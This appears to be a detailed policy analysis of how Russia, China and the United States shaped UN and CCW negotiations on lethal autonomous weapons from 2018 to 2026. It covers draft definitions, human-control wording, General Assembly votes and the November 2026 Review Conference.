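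Commanders have good reasons to avoid a weapon with all five traits, because they could not stop it, rely on it to attack the enemy or predict how it would change. A ban could still be useful, since such a weapon might appeal to a government that wanted to terrorise a population, but most armies would lose nothing by accepting the ban.

Russia's definition is open to similar criticism because it excludes ordnance. In a separate analysis for the Lieber Institute, Mako describes Russia's use of Lancet loitering munitions in Ukraine and says that a human still makes the final decision to attack. If a later Lancet chose its own targets, it would still be ordnance, so it would not be a LAWS under Russia's definition.

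Russia and China both say the talks should be about future weapons. In 2018 Russia complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no lethal autonomous weapons were in operation, and said the group could discuss only what future systems with "advanced" artificial intelligence might look like. It considered existing automated systems selective enough to comply with international humanitarian law and said armies should keep them. China argued in 2022 that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result harder to reach.

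China's argument is the more practical of the two. A narrow ban that the major military powers accept may do more good than a broad one they ignore, provided it covers weapons they might otherwise build. Russia is also right that a ban on everything the Pentagon calls autonomous would include guns and missiles that protect ships. But a state can define autonomous weapons broadly and ban only some of them, so Russia's point is a better argument against a broad ban than against a broad definition.

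Russia wrote in both 2018 and 2024 that a definition should allow for later developments, but it excludes all ordnance, however advanced. A munition built in 2035 with far better artificial intelligence would still be excluded. Excluding existing systems without a fixed date is also risky, because every future weapon becomes an existing one once an army fields it and could then be excluded too.

A definition based on what a weapon does should stay accurate longer, since "select and engage" applies equally to a simple sensor and an advanced AI system. The Pentagon can also revise its definition at the yearly reviews President Trump ordered if technology makes the wording outdated. States cannot amend a treaty as easily, so Russia and China have some reason to be careful about its scope. The expert group's rolling text nevertheless defines the weapons by function, an approach Russia had resisted.

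## Statements and drafting changes in the expert group, 2024 to September 2026

In 2024 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave delegations a draft text, so they had to say which words they wanted to change. The United States and Russia both opposed the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and, by several accounts, weakened the text on the last day of the talks. China defended the words "human judgment and control" but tried to loosen the measures that would put them into practice. All three then let the group adopt its report by consensus.

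An edit can reveal more than a position paper, because a delegate who wants to delete a clause has to identify it. But delegations made many of their edits in informal sessions that nobody recorded. The UN's transcripts of the open sessions are machine-generated, often from an interpreter's words, and contain errors. In one from 3 September 2026, a Chinese delegate mentions compromises on "the salinity", probably a mistranscription of "lethality". Many summaries of the talks come from groups campaigning for a treaty.

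### Defining the weapons

The May 2025 draft described LAWS as weapons that "select and engage a target" without human intervention. At an online consultation on 28 May, the United States, Israel, South Korea and Singapore asked the chair to restore the word "identify" from an earlier draft, according to a summary for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The American delegation argued that loitering munitions can generally identify a target, whereas a simple contact mine explodes when touched, and that mines already have their own rules. Austria replied that adding the word would leave only one of the chair's five examples of loitering munitions inside the definition.

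In den Bosch restored "identify" in December 2025 but added a sentence to keep the definition from narrowing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under the added sentence, a weapon still counts as a LAWS even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. In August 2026, China wanted to delete that sentence and to limit LAWS to weapons designed to kill people, but it got neither change. On 4 September, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to base it on either but had not adopted them, according to the United Nations transcript.

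The result was closer to American policy. The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a class they have chosen. A munition sent to hunt any enemy radar would therefore be a LAWS, but one sent against a particular radar battery would not. The Pentagon's directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

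Russia's own definition excludes ordnance, but In den Bosch's explanation contains no such exception. The group's definition does not prejudge future understandings, so Russia could still ask for the exception later.

### A phrase that the United States and Russia rejected

The draft of 8 November 2024 would have banned the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. A weapon's legality would have depended on what those words meant, so governments had good reason to argue over the wording.

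At the May 2025 consultation, the American delegation called the phrase a new term and said IHL does not require it. It argued that states already disagreed about what human control meant, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave more room for different readings. It acknowledged that controlling a weapon is one way to comply with the law, but wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and the measures that implement them. Russia said the phrase was subjective and had no general relation to international law. Israel also opposed it.

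The United States and Russia wanted nearly opposite things in its place. The United States warned against "a subjective approach that varies" with each state's policies. Russia told the same meeting that states should keep discretion over the forms and methods of control, which would produce that variation. The US complaint is also awkward for the United States, because the Pentagon has never said which levels of human judgment are "appropriate".

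China does not appear in Varella's summary. Varella does not claim to cover every speech, so this is only weak evidence that China stayed silent.

Australia agreed with the United States that human control is not a separate legal requirement, but supported the phrase as a compromise. The UK said much the same, adding that people need control to obey existing rules. The United States could therefore have accepted the phrase without changing its view of the law. Its stronger argument was that a vague term is hard to apply. South Korea suggested addressing this with a footnote or a one-page explanation of what the words meant.

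The United States also resubmitted its draft articles in 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the seven sponsors of the 2023 version. Delegations were still debating what the chair's phrase meant at the September 2025 session, according to Varella (*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, 2025).

### The drafts of December 2025 and July 2026

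In den Bosch's draft of 18 December 2025 made concessions to both sides. It moved the control phrase from the section on existing law to the one on rules specific to LAWS. This addressed the American point that existing law contains no such requirement, but it also made the phrase look more like a new rule. The paragraph now stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for the use of LAWS to comply with "international law, in particular IHL".

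The draft no longer contained the ban from November 2024. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the draft did not make clear that a weapon without human control should be illegal. The organisation also wanted the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, to restore a clause requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

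The December text of the GGE on LAWS instead listed measures through which states "should" ensure control. A human in the chain of command would assess the legal obligations. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and it would have a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction. Under these measures, a commander would limit how long a drone hunting tanks could operate and how many strikes it could make, but nobody would have to approve each strike.

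Delegations discussed this draft in March 2026. Russia and the United States, among others, still argued that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

In den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. By then he had removed "context-appropriate" from the central sentence, which now called for "human judgment and control", and a separate paragraph dealt with context. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that he had also restored references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

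The July draft no longer restricted LAWS to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which do not switch between military and civilian use. The ICRC asked for that limit to be restored, using the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that classed the bus as a target in the morning might strike it in the afternoon, when it was full of civilians.

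### Moving the word "human"

On 1 September 2026, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer modified "control". According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. The UK supported the change and partly confirmed this fear by calling human mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls that compliance may require.

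Israel also supported the new order, because it thought the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon. Japan and Australia agreed to the change. In 2025 the United States had objected to joining the two words, so the change moved the text toward the US position. The change also suits Russia, whose papers would let an "upper-level control system" intervene in place of a human operator.

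China disagreed with the United States on the central phrase and was closer to many supporters of a treaty. It told the group that human control should be "a core element" of the paragraph and joined African states, Pakistan and Mexico in asking for the original order. It also wanted to keep the statement that such control need not be constant.

Delegations argued just as much about the next sentence. Under in den Bosch's proposal, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly" provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Norway objected that this made a decision before launch sufficient, although the law requires constant care as circumstances change. Israel worried instead that the sentence might require a human decision for each use.

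Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Under that wording, if a bus stopped beside the tank an hour after launch, somebody would need a way to call off the drone. Under in den Bosch's sentence, the commander's decision an hour earlier might be enough. Singapore replied that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence against a threat arriving within seconds, and Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway reasonably answered that Ireland's wording would require only the ability to act whenever the law calls for a new judgment, not constant control.

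### American and Chinese edits to the measures

The United States and China both asked for changes to the list of practical measures that afternoon.

| Measure in the chair's text | American request | Chinese request |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Specify "human" command; assess expected effects, including civilian harm | Delete everything after "in particular" |
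| Limits on scale, targets, duration and area | Recast as measures that limit civilian harm; add changes of time or place | Keep only the types of target |
| No substantial change of mission unless a human makes or authorises it | Called it problematic in practice and in law | Feared that it implied constant human control |
| Timely deactivation or neutralisation | Only "to the extent feasible", once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose | Build in such capabilities "as needed" |

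Some of the American edits would have made the text stricter. The chair's draft called for ensuring that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. The United States said this was too weak because the law requires people to limit those effects where necessary. It also proposed a new measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack. In its view, a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm are always necessary.

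The American wording on deactivation was much looser than the chair's. A drone searching for tanks is still serving its military purpose, so the measure would not apply when the bus arrived. The proposed measure on cancelling an attack would apply, but again only as far as feasible. The United States defended that qualification by pointing to existing CCW protocols that use it. Intervention is sometimes impossible, but an army could also make it infeasible by buying weapons without a radio link.

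China asked for a stronger phrase about human control, but it mostly wanted to remove detail, which would weaken the list of ways to achieve that control. It called the limits on scale, duration and area "quite limiting" and argued that armies can comply with the law in different ways in different battles. Russia, though, had named limits of this kind in May 2025 as examples of how people exercise control. China's wording on deactivation was also much weaker than that of its 2022 paper, which required that humans be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

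American allies also resisted a binding list. Canada did not consider the measures to be cumulative obligations, Israel wanted to call them examples, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum, since the text set no maximum area or time.

### The revised draft of 3 September

In den Bosch issued a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half left. He had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that he feared "should" would weaken existing obligations.

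He had also dropped explainability and added "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising control. Sri Lanka protested that this could turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". The United States had argued two days earlier for using the idea of feasibility more widely. That argument may have inspired the addition, but in den Bosch did not say so.

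Most speakers were ready, or nearly ready, to accept the draft. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" that could not survive further weakening. China said it had made concessions but that some of its concerns, which it did not specify, were "yet to be responded to".

Russia and the United States argued that afternoon over a statement that IHL is "applicable regardless of the technology used". The words had appeared in an earlier draft, but in den Bosch had cut them at another delegation's request, and Russia wanted them back. The United States said that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on technology, and it offered a narrower version. Russia said it had never heard this objection, and the United States answered that it had raised it at earlier sessions. The words matter to Russia because it argues against new law on the ground that existing law covers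 any technology.

In den Bosch then moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening.

### The last day

On 26 September *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the report, they removed language requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a clause on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave the room.

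The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The *Post* relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the *Post*'s questions.

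On the afternoon of 3 September, Peru praised the draft's provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed that they had been kept. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) found all three missing from the final report, along with the reference to ethical considerations. Delegations must therefore have removed the three provisions in the last day and a half of the talks.

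Reuters separately reported on 4 September that opposition from the United States and Russia had put the outcome of the talks in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Two diplomatic sources said both governments had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries at the meeting supported. Reuters and the *Post* may have spoken to some of the same people, but Reuters published three weeks earlier, while the talks were still going on.

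The claim about human review of targets is less certain. The nearest clause in the December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, in particular "with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". The clause describes a general assessment and does not clearly require anyone to check each target. The *Post* may have described it loosely, or delegations may have written a stricter clause in the closed sessions.

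On 1 September, China had asked to shorten the same clause by deleting everything after "in particular". In the December wording, this would have removed the references to target selection and ethics. Xinhua's summary does not mention the request. China, like the United States and Russia, wanted less detail in the clause, though none of the reports attributes last-day deletions to it.

The news summaries also do not distinguish the American deletions from the Russian ones. Russia had the clearer motive, since it had already rejected such language in its June 2026 paper. The Pentagon's own directive, by contrast, requires weapons to be reliable, and 谭 notes that several of its provisions resemble those deleted in Geneva. The United States probably objected to an international standard by which others could judge its weapons, rather than to reliability itself.

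Several important losses came before the last day, and in den Bosch made some of them openly in the hope of reaching consensus.

| What the text lost | Last draft known to contain it | What is known about its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using LAWS without context-appropriate control | November 2024 | Gone by December 2025 |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | December 2025 | Gone by July 2026 |
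| Paragraph on making and transferring unlawful LAWS | July 2026 | The chair removed it by 3 September |
| Explainability | July 2026 | The chair removed it by 3 September |
| Predictability and reliability | 3 September 2026 | The *Post* attributes this to the United States and Russia |

### The text that the group adopted

The final meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September. According to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement by 128 countries. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

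The report keeps the phrase "control and human judgment", in the word order that China had opposed. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report requires both in order to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. The report also describes how people exercise the two and lists measures for doing so. It still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which retains part of the idea behind explainability.

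Human Rights Watch says that the final text narrowed the relevant law from all international law to IHL alone. In den Bosch's description of the control paragraph is broader and matches a phrase that the United States had proposed on 1 September. Norway understood the American phrase to include human rights law where it applies in armed conflict. If In den Bosch's description is accurate, that paragraph narrowed the relevant law less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

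The United States and China did not get everything they wanted either. Both had criticised a measure on mission parameters authorised by a human, but Turkey was still referring to it a few hours before the adoption. Turkey read the measure as allowing a weapon to act by itself within those parameters. It also said for the record that "control and human judgment" should not require constant direct human control.

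Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it. Russia called human control "an important element" in complying with international humanitarian law, but said its position on regulation was unchanged.

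## Votes in the UN General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by a wide margin every year since 2023. Russia voted against the first three, China abstained in 2023 and 2025, and the United States supported the first but reportedly opposed the third.

A government votes on a whole text, which usually covers several subjects, so it may vote "no" because it objects to a treaty, a new forum or a single phrase. None of the three governments objected to human control in the explanations they gave for their votes in 2023 and 2025, and neither did Russia in 2024.

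### The totals

The totals below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, first for the First Committee and then for the General Assembly plenary. The last three columns show how each government voted in the committee.

| Resolution | Committee total | Plenary total | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8 | 152 in favour | Against | Abstained | In favour |
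| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Against | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Against | Abstained | Reportedly against |
| 2026 resolution | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The 2023 votes are the best documented, because the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists every state that opposed the draft or abstained. In 2025 the chair read out only totals, according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia and Israel said they were voting against, and China said it had abstained. The US vote is less certain, because no US delegate explained it after the result.

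The figure for 2026 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is probably a committee total, since the campaign used nearly the same headline, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, for the previous year's committee vote. Given its record, Russia probably voted "no" again in 2026. But all three governments had let the expert group adopt its report that September, and a resolution based on that report might have changed some votes.

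Small changes in the totals mean little, because attendance varies. In 2024, 161 states voted in favour in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* records that five more, including Botswana and Grenada, then voted in favour in the plenary. The resulting 166 votes were a record, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted, but only two more than the 2023 committee total.

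The UN library's entry for the adopted text of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia and China among the additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, since both had told the committee a few weeks earlier why they would not support the draft.

### What the Assembly asked for

In 2023 the Assembly stressed the urgency of addressing the subject, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force. The resulting report went much further than the resolution. Klare and Liang (2024) write in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons functioning without human control or oversight. Voting for the resolution had not committed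 states to this proposal.

In 2024 the Assembly arranged an additional forum, informal consultations open to all UN members, which took place in New York in May 2025.

The 2025 text was more cautious in one respect, because it provided for no further talks in New York. In the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the sponsors called on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". They noted Guterres's calls for a binding treaty without endorsing them, and stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", so that states comply with the law and somebody remains responsible.

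The paragraph on the role of humans is the only one in the 2025 draft about what people should do when a weapon is used. Any delegation can request a separate vote on a paragraph it dislikes, and delegations requested eleven that year, but none on this paragraph. But its wording is easy to accept, since a government that considers a launch order sufficient human involvement can say that a human has played a role.

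A government that wants stricter language may also abstain. Turkey abstained in 2023 and told the committee that using these weapons without meaningful human control would conflict with the law of war.

### Russia's objections, paragraph by paragraph

The separate votes of 2025 show more precisely what Russia opposed than its vote on the whole text does. The table lists the main ones, and the Russian column shows what Russia's delegate announced just before the voting.

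| Subject of the paragraph | Result | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 | 144-1-9 | Against | Abstained |
| International law, including human rights law, applies | 140-0-9 | Abstained | Abstained |
| Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty | 135-3-14 | Against | Abstained |
| Asks CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 135-5-13 | Against | Abstained |
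| Puts the subject on the next session's agenda | 140-4-8 | Against | Abstained |
| Role of humans in the use of force | No separate vote | | |

Russia was therefore voting against a treaty and against the Assembly's involvement. Its delegate had urged other states to do the same, but few did. If Russia voted as announced, it was the only state to oppose even a mention of the earlier resolutions.

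The pattern was similar in 2023, when Russia voted against paragraphs that cited a Human Rights Council resolution, praised regional conferences, invited the views of campaigners and industry, and put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda. No country voted against the paragraph that asked governments for their views on the role of humans.

Russia gave its fullest explanation of its votes in November 2024, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It listed ten paragraphs it had voted against and said it had abstained on the others put to a separate vote. It singled out the paragraph that set up the New York consultations, arguing that the sponsors' real aim was "to launch a parallel discussion track" that would undermine the expert group, with inclusiveness as a pretext. It also rejected "artificial deadlines"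 and any attempt to prejudge the result of the talks.

The charge that the Assembly was creating a parallel track was reasonable in 2024, when it was setting up a second set of talks. The charge was weaker in 2025, when the sponsors directed the work back to the CCW. Russia then argued instead that the sponsors were rewriting the expert group's mandate. This argument had some merit, because the sponsors' paragraph on future negotiations left out the mandate's requirements for consensus and for not prejudging the nature of an instrument. Israel voted "no" partly for this reason. But the paragraph did not require the instrument to be binding, so a state could have voted for it and later negotiated a political declaration.

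Russia also objected to academics, campaigners and companies joining the discussion on an equal footing with states, and it argued that human rights law applies only in peacetime. Neither objection is about whether an operator must be able to stop an attack.

### China's abstentions and its support for a treaty

In November 2025, China abstained on a resolution that favoured negotiations, and on all eleven paragraphs put to a separate vote. In its explanation of vote, it repeated that states should agree on the defining characteristics of LAWS before negotiating a binding treaty.

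China's delegate gave two reasons. The first was that the CCW is the right forum and that nothing should disrupt the expert group. This explains China's 2023 abstention fairly well, because China feared then that a new discussion in the Assembly would do harm. But it does not explain why China abstained on the 2025 paragraph about negotiations, where the Assembly asked the CCW's own parties to finish the expert group's work.

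The second reason was that the text kept referring to "autonomous weapons systems" and left out lethality, which China considers essential. China made the same complaint in 2023, and the complaint fits the narrow definition in China's papers. China wants a treaty on a small class of weapons, so it has some reason not to vote for a text about a much larger class.

China could still have voted for the draft and recorded its reservation. India did something similar, voting in favour but abstaining on the paragraph that mentioned human rights law. China has also become slightly more reserved. In 2023 it abstained on every separate vote except the one on a paragraph about the "serious challenges and concerns" that military technology raises. In 2025 it abstained on a nearly identical paragraph.

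China's abstentions are therefore consistent with the conditions it sets for a treaty, but a government pressing for a treaty would probably have voted differently. Klare and Liang report that in 2024 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots listed China among the states that opposed a treaty or were undecided. By abstaining, China has avoided both voting with Russia and endorsing any particular step towards negotiations.

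### The American change of vote

In 2023 an American delegate told the committee that the United States supported the resolution, although parts of it "could be further refined". The United States valued a report that would take all states' views into account, but it opposed a parallel process or anything else that would weaken the expert group's central role.

By that standard, the 2025 text should have been easier to accept than the previous one, since it provided for no new talks outside Geneva. If the United States voted against it, as reported, it may have objected to the reference to future negotiations, or the Trump administration may have taken a new view of the UN's role.

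The vote on a different resolution supports the second explanation. On 6 November 2025, the day it voted on autonomous weapons, the committee also voted on a Dutch and South Korean draft about artificial intelligence in the military domain. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that this time it voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The article gives 166 votes in favour, but the UN transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), gives 163. The two drafts are easy to confuse because each drew five votes against.

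The American delegate said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In the American view, the resolution might lead to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and American forces. The delegate added that the United States would gladly discuss the subject outside the UN with other countries.

This fear is about where the process could lead, since the draft itself was modest. It mainly added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which the UN expected to cost about $78,000. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". That is a fair answer to the claim that they were already building a regime, but it cannot reassure a government that objects to the UN taking up the subject at all.

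Russia also voted against the draft, but for nearly the opposite reason, so the matching votes do not mean that the two countries agreed. Russia complained that the sponsors were promoting "an exclusively Western approach" through the idea of responsible use, which the United States had itself spread through its 2023 political declaration.

The United States was voting against many UN texts at the time, so this single "no" is weak evidence of its views on autonomous weapons. The same day, it cast the only vote against the annual report of the UN Disarmament Commission, a body it called paralysed. Russia had just recommended that commission as a cheaper place to discuss military AI.

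### A vote against human control of nuclear weapons

The central demand of one resolution from the 2025 session was that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command systems that use artificial intelligence. The Assembly adopted it in plenary by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not.

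Even this vote does not show that the nine want machines to launch nuclear weapons. In early 2023 the United States had proposed that humans keep control of decisions to use them. The nuclear powers may have objected to the resolution's reference to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", or to the Assembly making demands about their command systems.

### Whether the talks should leave the CCW

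Many of these votes reflect a dispute about where states should negotiate. Supporters of a larger role for the Assembly argue that the CCW leaves out too many countries and lets a few members block progress. Roughly a third of UN members have not joined the convention. Indonesia welcomed the first resolution because it brought these states into the discussion, and Brazil hoped for "fresher views". Egypt blamed the lack of results in Geneva on states that believe they can keep their dominance in these technologies. According to Klare and Liang, by August 2024 Brazil was telling the expert group that consensus must not become an excuse for delay and that "all avenues should be explored".

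Russia replies that the expert group is already open to everyone and includes the states that are developing the technology. However, states outside the CCW take no part in the group's decisions. Russia also dismissed the May 2025 consultations in New York, saying that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions. That may be accurate, but delegations had also been repeating their positions in Geneva for more than ten years.

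The better argument for keeping negotiations in Geneva is that the main military powers might stay out of a treaty made in New York. Many governments that want progress accept this argument. The United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) records that in November 2025 the United Kingdom spoke for fifteen states, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. They supported parts of the resolution but said any negotiations "must take place within the framework of the CCW". South Africa had been protective of the expert group from the start. It voted for the 2023 resolution but abstained on the request for a report from the Secretary-General, partly to respect the Geneva process.

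India's votes show how much the choice of forum can matter. In 2023 India voted "no" alongside Russia because it thought a second process would duplicate the work in Geneva. In 2025 it voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, though it still called the CCW the appropriate place for the subject.

The large majorities overstate support for moving the talks from Geneva to New York, and probably for a treaty as well, because a state could vote for the 2025 resolution either because it wanted a ban or because it wanted the expert group to finish its work and leave the result open. If the sponsors asked the Assembly to begin treaty negotiations in New York, they could not count on all 164 states that voted in favour in December 2025. For now the main talks remain in Geneva, where the CCW parties agreed in November 2026 to continue until 2028, according to Arab News'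 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

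## Negotiating conduct at the November 2026 Review Conference

Russia did more than any other government to keep the Seventh Review Conference from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States also opposed a binding treaty, but diplomats said its delegates were looking for a compromise. China reportedly supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and ended by asking the expert group to write an "instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

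A government's conduct in a negotiation can show how hard it will work to prevent something, which is hard to tell from its papers or votes. But most of the bargaining took place in closed meetings, and the final document does not name the states that objected. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the main source for the changes of wording on the last night. It is a newsletter article by a campaigner at Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

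### The proposals

On 22 October fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report. Seven governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then submitted a plan for a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than hold another round of discussions. Another proposal in the conference papers allowed until 2028, and Løvold reports that a clear majority backed that deadline early in the week.

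The United States had argued the opposite in a working paper of 4 November, saying that a non-binding text would be best because states could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and update it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers and the adopted final document, gives the main differences between the plans.

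| Plan | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Slower proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

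The American argument about speed has some merit, since a protocol binds no state until enough states have ratified it. But the United States wanted five years for its non-binding text, while the seven states wanted a draft treaty within one year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told *The Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Governments can easily update a non-binding text, but they can also easily abandon it.

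Some European governments took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises reports by Politico and NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the governments resisting binding rules.

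*The Guardian* went further and listed France and Germany among the countries that wanted a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October call, which both countries had joined, and with the French document, part of which would have been binding. Perhaps both governments wanted negotiations to start but were flexible about the result.

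Jurist reports that, halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they would make up about three quarters of its 128 parties. States "open to" negotiating can include governments that would go along with a treaty without pressing for it. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) quotes the campaign's larger figure of 130 supporters, which covers countries worldwide. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a narrower count of states that were ready by September to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

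A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia and the United States could therefore have let other states negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and then stayed out. They may have opposed negotiations because they expected other governments to judge their weapons by the protocol anyway.

### Russia's objection to the agenda

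On the first morning, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his personal view that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. He added that many delegations consider the EU hypocritical because it speaks strongly about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza.

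The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, so the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, held the talks informally all week. This kept Russia from blocking the talks over procedure, but it could still veto the result. The parties could not formally review how the convention was working, the main purpose of a Review Conference, and also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration.

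The informal talks also gave outsiders less access. Stanciuc writes that Russia kept out observers, including the EU. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair to protest the exclusion of several non-member countries, according to the *Guardian* report.

Russia had used this tactic before. In November 2023 it objected to observers participating in the annual meeting of CCW parties. The meeting then took place informally, and delegates negotiated the outcome behind closed doors (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*). A year later Russia refused to confirm the rules unless the meeting restricted what observers could do (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society*, 2024). The 2023 meeting still gave the expert group a new mandate, so such procedural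 disputes do not make agreement impossible, but they do make it harder for outsiders to see who opposed what.

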